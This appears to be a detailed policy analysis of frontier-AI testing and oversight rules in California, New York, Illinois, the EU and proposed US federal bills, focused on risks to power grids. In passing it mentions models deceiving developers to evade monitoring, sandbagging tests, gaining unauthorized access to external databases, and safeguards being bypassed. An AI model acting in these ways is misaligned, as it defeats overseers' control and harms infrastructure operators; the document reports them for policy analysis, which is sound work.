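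In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, which combines mandatory safety frameworks with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In a statement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That is close to the idea behind a duty of care, but the sponsors had not yet published the wording that would show how much developers would have to do.

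Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules among the leading proposals, but did not list a general duty of care. Lawmakers had not agreed on what to put in a final bill.

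## What must developers do before release under the rules now in place?

As of early December 2026, only the European Union directly requires developers to test their models, and only the most powerful ones. California requires large developers to write and publish their own testing plan, follow it, and report the results when they release a model. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, and the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements. No rule requires developers to test their models on a simulated power grid.

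| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Compulsory test? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report by the time of release | Only what the developer's own framework promises | $1 million per violation |
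| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Same as California | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce the risks | Yes, but the developer chooses the tasks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
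| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | No | None |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | No particular test | None |

### California

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. On testing, it must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, checks whether a model has reached them, adds protections based on the results, reviews the results and protections before deciding to release, and uses outside assessors. The other subjects include protecting unreleased models against theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

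Every developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must do this again for a substantially modified version of the model. A system card, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, is enough if it contains this information.

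SB 53 lets the developer publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, according to AGORA's copy of the act. Utilities could therefore learn that a new model is good at attacking industrial controllers on the same day hackers get access to it. The act doesn't require the developer to show the report to any official beforehand.

The developer may also black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Blacking out details makes sense for a record of how a model broke into a controller, because attackers could use it as a manual. But the public may then see less of the tests that matter most to the grid than of other tests.

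#### What the act makes a developer test

SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. The developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has crossed the developer's thresholds, and must then comply with what it wrote. The law doesn't specify a test, a number of attempts or a pass mark. A company that commits in its framework to 300 runs against a simulated utility must carry out 300 runs, while a company that commits only to a set of hacking puzzles has to run only those puzzles.

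A framework with no assessments would probably break the law, because the developer would have nothing to say about its thresholds and no results to summarize at release. Above that minimum, each company decides how thorough its assessments should be.

SB 53 itself never bars a company from releasing a model after a bad test result, but the company's own framework might, and the law makes some of those voluntary promises enforceable. If a company commits in its framework to not releasing a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards, and then releases one without them, the state can seek a penalty for breaking that commitment.

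The company can still change the promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a developer loosen a threshold, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later. A court might decide that the old version applied until the company published the new one, but the act doesn't settle the point.

#### Penalties

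Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that skips 100 promised test runs may have committed one violation or many.

The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't. New York's and Illinois' main penalty clauses have the same gap.

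The act may make the reports somewhat more reliable because it bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a model took over a simulated substation in 3 of 50 attempts and the company reported only the 47 failures, the report would probably be misleading, and the company couldn't easily claim good faith.

State officials would have trouble noticing that a developer had skipped its tests unless someone inside the company told them. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

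### New York

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the later date gives developers more time to prepare. The Act requires nearly the same framework and transparency report as California's law. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't require any particular test either.

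California asks how a developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a New York regulator could more easily argue that a page of general principles isn't enough.

#### Registration

New York also requires a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This condition on release doesn't depend on what the model can do. The company must give its names, its addresses and people for officials to contact. If it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a small sum for a large company.

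With the register, the state will at least know whom to call in an emergency. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run it.

The office can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements. For instance, it could require developers to send it their frameworks. These powers concern information, so the office probably couldn't order a developer to run a test that isn't in the developer's own framework.

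#### Incident reports

In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours to an authority that can respond, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's regulator may pass reports on to other government bodies, including the attorney general.

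Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so they are likely to happen after release. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, which can happen before release. This applies even if nobody was hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company that discovers this a week before a launch must tell the state within three days, but neither law requires it to postpone the launch.

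### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Like New York's law, it requires registration and reports within 72 hours. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

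The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the bill's final passage, also requires developers to write and follow a framework starting in January 2028, and to register starting a year earlier. Large developers already need a framework for California, so the later date in Illinois probably won't change much.

#### What the auditor checks

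The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, along with other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for files that describe successful attacks, but they make complicated test records harder to check.

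The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) makes clear that the audit checks compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model again. The auditor should find the missing 100 runs if a company promised 300 and carried out 200, but can report full compliance if it promised ten and carried out ten, even though ten failures prove very little. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor is verifying the company's conduct and has no duty to decide whether its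 model is safe.

#### Objections to the audit

Critics in Illinois worried about who the auditors would be. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Legislators then added rules on qualifications and confidential information. The newspaper publisher CNHI reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance.

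Under the act, auditors mostly compare what a company did with what it promised, as financial auditors do. Her objection would be stronger if they had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. But the more vaguely a company writes its framework, the more subjective the comparison becomes. An auditor can count test runs, for example, but can't easily determine whether a company carried out "appropriate" testing.

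Another complaint was that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would start with the same rules. An annual audit does add some cost, but the expense is small for companies of this size, and the requirement doesn't conflict with the California or New York laws.

Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to the General Assembly's text. Researchers could then collect the results automatically and compare models more easily, provided that companies measure the same things.

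The penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires the developer to evaluate its model regardless of the company's own policy. The evaluation must use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and it must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

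These duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk, and the European Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to be tested for the European market, but none of the three state laws would cover it.

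Article 55 doesn't specify which protocols to use. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

#### The steps in the code

1. The developer writes a safety and security framework, which it must complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.
2. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. It then works out how each harm might come about.
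3. It tests the model. The code accepts several methods, including benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people. Testers must bring out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.
4. Outside evaluators test it too. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.
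5. The developer compares the results with risk levels that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back or add protections and assess the model again.
6. It sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later.

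The code addresses several weaknesses in the state laws. A company can't ignore cyberattacks or define them so narrowly that attacks directed by people don't count. It also can't test a model with a tiny computing budget and then report that the model failed at the task. The regulator receives a full account of the tests, whereas California receives only what the company publishes.

But the developer still chooses the test tasks and decides how much risk to accept. It could test its model thoroughly on office networks and never try it against industrial controllers, if it could defend that choice to the AI Office. The code also requires less public disclosure than California does in one respect, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

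If a model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure after release, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning of the disruption. The deadline for a death is ten days.

#### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to persuade the Commission by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

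The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, several hundred times the most California could collect for one violation. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is little time to investigate a developer and reach a decision.

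### Federal arrangements

No federal rule in the United States requires developers to test a model before release. The administration relies on voluntary cooperation, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) finds that its policy concentrates on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. That focus makes the federal programme relevant to power grids, even though it is voluntary.

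#### The June order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how much ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies would then design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The testing framework followed in August.

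Unlike the state laws, which select models by the computation used in training, the order selects them by what they can do, so a small model with exceptional hacking skill could qualify. Because the process is classified, outsiders such as utilities can't check whether the government's benchmarks include attacks on industrial controllers or only on ordinary computers.

The order also directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse that reviews and shares information about software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). This could give utilities usable warnings based on test results.

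Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. A company can therefore refuse the government access to its model, or grant access and release the model whatever the government finds. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Tech Policy Press reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use the order to gain more control over developers.

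The government can't punish a company that declines the tests, so the least careful developer can avoid them. But companies that want government contracts or goodwill may find its requests hard to refuse, as OpenAI's restricted first release of GPT-5.6 suggests.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight:

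- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems

The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This covers a model that attacks a utility on its own. The Accord is less clear about a model that helps a criminal attack one, although monitoring a model's cybersecurity abilities should reveal that danger too.

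The Accord isn't law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method, leaving the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. The Accord sets no threshold above which a company must withhold a model. The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House later set deadlines, in a timetable published after administration officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same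 date to review compliance.

The Accord's auditors should therefore start work a year before those in Illinois. But the reported terms don't include Illinois' rules on conflicts of interest, access to records and publication. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, the Accord doesn't require the company to tell the public.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence so far on how well developers obey these rules, because most of the rules are new. Of the three states, only California had a law in effect during 2026. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees.

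Companies began publishing frameworks before any law required them, so researchers could already assess them. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52 percent. The criteria are much more demanding than SB 53, so a company can score low without breaking the law. The scores show how weak a framework can be while still addressing the subjects on California's list.

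The first public dispute about compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had rated High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal by itself over a long period, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

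To resolve that dispute, a court would have had to interpret a document that one of the parties had written and could rewrite. A statute that listed the safeguards required for models with dangerous hacking ability would have avoided this problem, though it might have required the wrong safeguards.

The California Attorney General's lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents doesn't by itself show that the company failed to test a model or follow its framework.

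SB 53 may also leave the state uninformed when models gain unauthorized access to external databases, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues report has already happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but such a break-in probably doesn't count as one unless someone is hurt, the harm amounts to a catastrophe or the model deceives its developer. The researchers want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report generally favours the law, and several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that implements it.

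### Is disclosure the right place to start?

In an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislative staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, and supporters called it a first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The best argument for starting this way is that nobody knew in 2025 which tests a law should require. A statute written that year might have required testing models on hacking puzzles that they now solve almost every time. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend "trust but verify" partly by arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise. Governments can decide what to require after seeing several companies' methods.

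Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53's signing, which suggests that a disclosure law can lead to stronger rules rather than replace them. The laws also make it riskier for a company to abandon its tests quietly, since it would have to rewrite its framework in public or break the law.

The argument against these rules is that each developer sets its own testing standard. Suppose two companies have equally powerful models. One promises 300 test runs against simulated industrial controllers, but runs out of time and releases its model after 250. The other promises "appropriate evaluations", tests its model on ten puzzles, and releases it on the same day. The first company has broken the law, while the second may have complied despite testing far less, so a lawyer would advise other developers to make the vaguer promise.

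Publicity can partly correct this. Customers, journalists and investors can read both frameworks and ask why one is so thin. But a utility can't stop attackers from using a badly tested model against it. Public pressure also works best when readers can compare results, and SB 53 makes this difficult. Its findings call for "standardized" reporting, yet the act lets one company publish a success rate and another write that it found no significant risk.

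Legislators could fix much of this without prescribing the tests. They could require every large developer to report which industrial systems it simulated, how many attempts it made, how much computing power it allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. A company that had run no such tests would have to say so. New York's regulator may already be able to ask for some of this information through its power to add reporting requirements.

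## Who should run the tests, and who may stop a release?

Under most US proposals, the developer would test its own model, an outside body would check the work, and a federal official or a judge could stop a dangerous release. The American AI Security Act goes further by sending every covered model to a government agency before release and generally requiring the developer to carry out the agency's recommendations. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but the federal government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June without such a law.

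### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | None | Knows the model well but power grids poorly | Protects its own secrets but can't see classified intelligence | Fastest, because it can test during training | Has the engineers and computing power |
| The developer pays an outside verifier | Partial, because the developer is the customer | Strong on AI, uneven on industrial equipment | Depends on contracts and security clearances | Fairly fast if the developer gives access early | Few firms do this work |
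| A government body tests | Independent of the company but not of politicians | Knows how attackers work | Can use classified information | Depends on staff and on early access | Limited by budgets and government pay |
| A government body must approve | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above | Slowest, because every launch waits | Needs the most staff |

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a company checks its own product. US regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to the company's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But regulators delegate because the manufacturer's engineers understand the aircraft best, and AI developers likewise understand their own models best.

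No single body knows enough to test whether an AI model could be used to attack power grids. A good arrangement would include the developer, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories and the utilities, no matter who is formally in charge.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the tester finds a problem or runs out of time. A government tester that can't block a release can only warn the developer, who may release the model anyway. If a release needs government approval, a slow or short-staffed agency can delay a harmless model for months.

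### The proposals as procedures

#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers of developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer, meaning a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, needs a licensed verifier.

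A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, staff and how it would keep its methods current. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

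The verifier must judge whether a company's promises and protections are good enough, which is a broader task than that of an Illinois auditor, who mainly checks whether a company kept its promises. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

That standard may be very easy to meet. Suppose a model brings its users $5 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to one blackout costing $10 billion. In money terms, the benefits outweigh the risk unless the chance of the blackout exceeds 50 percent a year. A cheap filter might cut a 10 percent chance to 1 percent, but the model would pass without it. Under negligence law, a court would consider whether the filter was worth its cost. A verifier could give extra weight to deaths, or read "adequate" mitigation more strictly, but the definition doesn't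 require either.

The bill has no approval step. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer can release a model between reports. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer must tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations.

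A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks up to ten years in prison.

In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for further improvements.

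#### The American AI Security Act

Representative Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA review AI models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer would submit it with information about its training, safety tests and launch plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

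The review lasts 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency can extend it only once, by another 30 days. The review doesn't require an imminent danger, so the NSA could recommend changes to a model that merely had a worrying ability.

#### Anthropic's draft

The bill Anthropic has offered to lawmakers would leave the final decision on suspending a model to a court. Registered evaluators would periodically examine a company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. According to CNA, no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

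Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One reason to agree is that the draft would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the company can challenge the order afterwards.

#### An Energy Department programme and other proposals

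In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

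The bill requires participation but not a passing result. Its main purpose is to gather evidence that the department would use to plan permanent federal oversight. The choice of department makes sense for attacks on the grid, because the bill lists threats to critical infrastructure among the dangers and the department's laboratories already study industrial control systems.

Under Senator Cantwell's framework, a developer whose model failed its audit would presumably have to delay the release.

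The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to others only if they earned at least $500 million the year before. A new model has earned nothing, so the department probably couldn't use this power to stop a first release, though it could stop an established product.

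### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes testing a new model on day 0. Working alone, the model took control of a simulated grid company's substations in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer plans to release it on day 30, with filters it considers adequate. An outside evaluator disagrees on day 5 and judges the danger imminent.

| Day | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
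|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the NSA the model and its test results | The verifier already has access to the developer's records and staff | An evaluator is examining the model |
| 5 | The review continues | The verifier decides that the danger is imminent | The evaluator finishes its assessment and reaches the same conclusion |
| 8 | The review continues | Last day for the verifier to tell the Secretary of Commerce | Last day for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department |
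| 10 | The review continues | The Secretary issues a provisional order against release | The department asks a judge to suspend the model |
| 20 | The review continues | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing | The judge considers the request |
| 30 | The NSA extends its review, so the launch can't go ahead | The order prevents the launch | The launch goes ahead unless the judge has ruled |
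| 50 | The review continues | Last day for the Secretary to decide the developer's appeal | |
| 55 | The review continues | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it | |
| 60 | The NSA makes its recommendations, or the developer may release the model | A final order issued on day 54 would last until day 144 | |

The dates on which the Secretary and the department act are assumptions. The FRONTIER Act gives the verifier 72 hours but sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond to a referral. If the Secretary did nothing for three weeks, the launch would go ahead. In Anthropic's draft, the timing depends on the judge. Federal courts can issue emergency orders within days, but a dispute over classified evidence and unfamiliar tests could easily take longer.

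Whether the evaluator calls an attack "imminent" matters even more. Suppose it decides that the filters are too weak but no attack is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the government couldn't suspend the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that had previously found the company's protections adequate would have until day 12 to withdraw that finding. The developer's formal response and the verifier's opinion of it would be due at the Commerce Department by day 33, three days after the launch.

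Gottheimer's bill works better for acting on test results, which rarely show that an attack is imminent. It would let the NSA ask for stronger filters or restricted access without first finding an emergency.

### Verifiers that developers pay

A verifier has a reason to avoid upsetting a developer that can replace it, even though most financial audits are honest and companies pay the accountants who do them.

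A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strong this pressure can be. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

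A second inspector could check a chimney measurement by repeating it, but two competent teams may test the same AI model and get different results. This makes a lenient verifier harder to catch, which is a reason for stricter rules on who chooses and pays the verifier.

The FRONTIER Act includes part of the Gujarat remedy. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements, and the Commerce Department must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. But the developer still chooses its verifier. The bill forbids making compliance auditors' pay depend on the result, and leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to the department. Anthropic's draft also bans result-based pay, but the ban wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable evaluator next time.

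The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits. A family could sue over a death or serious injury only if it had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A factory that lost its equipment in a blackout couldn't sue the verifier at all. The protection may persuade firms to enter a new and risky line of work, but it removes one reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence has to deter carelessness instead.

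Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thinks that doing without such verifiers would be riskier than relying on them. He was discussing the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. He has a point if the alternative is that nobody checks the developer. Legislators could have the government assign the verifiers and charge developers a fee, which would keep the private expertise and remove much of the conflict of interest.

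### Can the government do the work?

Britain's AISI shows that a government body can test frontier models well. It has found serious weaknesses in models before release, and its results often attract more attention than the developers' own. But it needed five months to build its hardest cyber range, so an agency with 30 days to review a model can only use tests it has already built.

The closest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The executive branch set it up, and Congress has never formally authorized it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorized the center, with $100 million a year for three years. Developers spend more than $100 million on training a single leading model. The draft would also have created a shared testing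 programme involving the Energy Department.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes neither provision. It gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, then has the same office license verifiers, review incident reports and oversee assessments. It authorizes fees to cover the cost of registering developers but no general budget. Commenting on the June draft, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

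A shortage of verifiers could also delay the main duty. Very large developers have a year to hire a verifier, but the year starts only when the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that has room for a client, so the duty never begins if no suitable firm applies. If the department takes the full 180 days to write its rules and licenses a firm the next day, a company could wait until about 18 months after the bill becomes law to hire a verifier.

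The NSA has far more hackers than a new office in the Commerce Department would, but it may not have enough people who understand protective relays. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign computers partly by exploiting software flaws. A model that finds new flaws could endanger utilities but also help the NSA, which might want to keep some of those flaws secret. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world using a hacking tool widely believed to have been stolen from the agency.

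Congress has noticed the shortage of staff. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed pilot programme at CISA to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. They could be very useful in testing, but there would need to be rules to stop those from AI companies from reviewing their former employers.

### When the deadline passes

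The missed-deadline rule in Gottheimer's bill protects companies from an agency that delays out of caution or neglect. But it also lets companies release models unreviewed when the NSA is busiest, such as when several companies finish models in the same month or during a foreign attack. A developer could also make the review harder by submitting disorganized documents, unless the rules let the agency pause the deadline.

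Experience with drugs suggests that deadlines affect what reviewers decide as well as how long they take. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers, and the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Agency staff disputed the data and the result. Under Gottheimer's bill, an AI developer could go ahead with a release if the reviewer missed the deadline, whereas a drug company has to keep waiting.

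As a compromise, the law could let a developer release a model if the agency missed its deadline to respond, but only if the model had shown little ability on a short attack test. If the model had taken control of simulated controllers, the developer would have to wait for the agency's decision. The agency would then have an incentive to reserve its time for the dangerous models.

### Political misuse and the June suspension

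An official who can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rivals. The best recent evidence is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

The legal basis for the suspension is less certain. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". Such a letter tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one reportedly covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found ways around their safeguards. An export rule doesn't ordinarily stop sales to Americans, so the letter alone may not explain the whole suspension.

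If that account is right, the government dealt with a safety problem by using a law written to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. The department can send such a letter without public notice or a hearing, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The government could therefore stop a model quickly. But export law sets no test that a developer can pass in advance, and it doesn't require officials to publish evidence.

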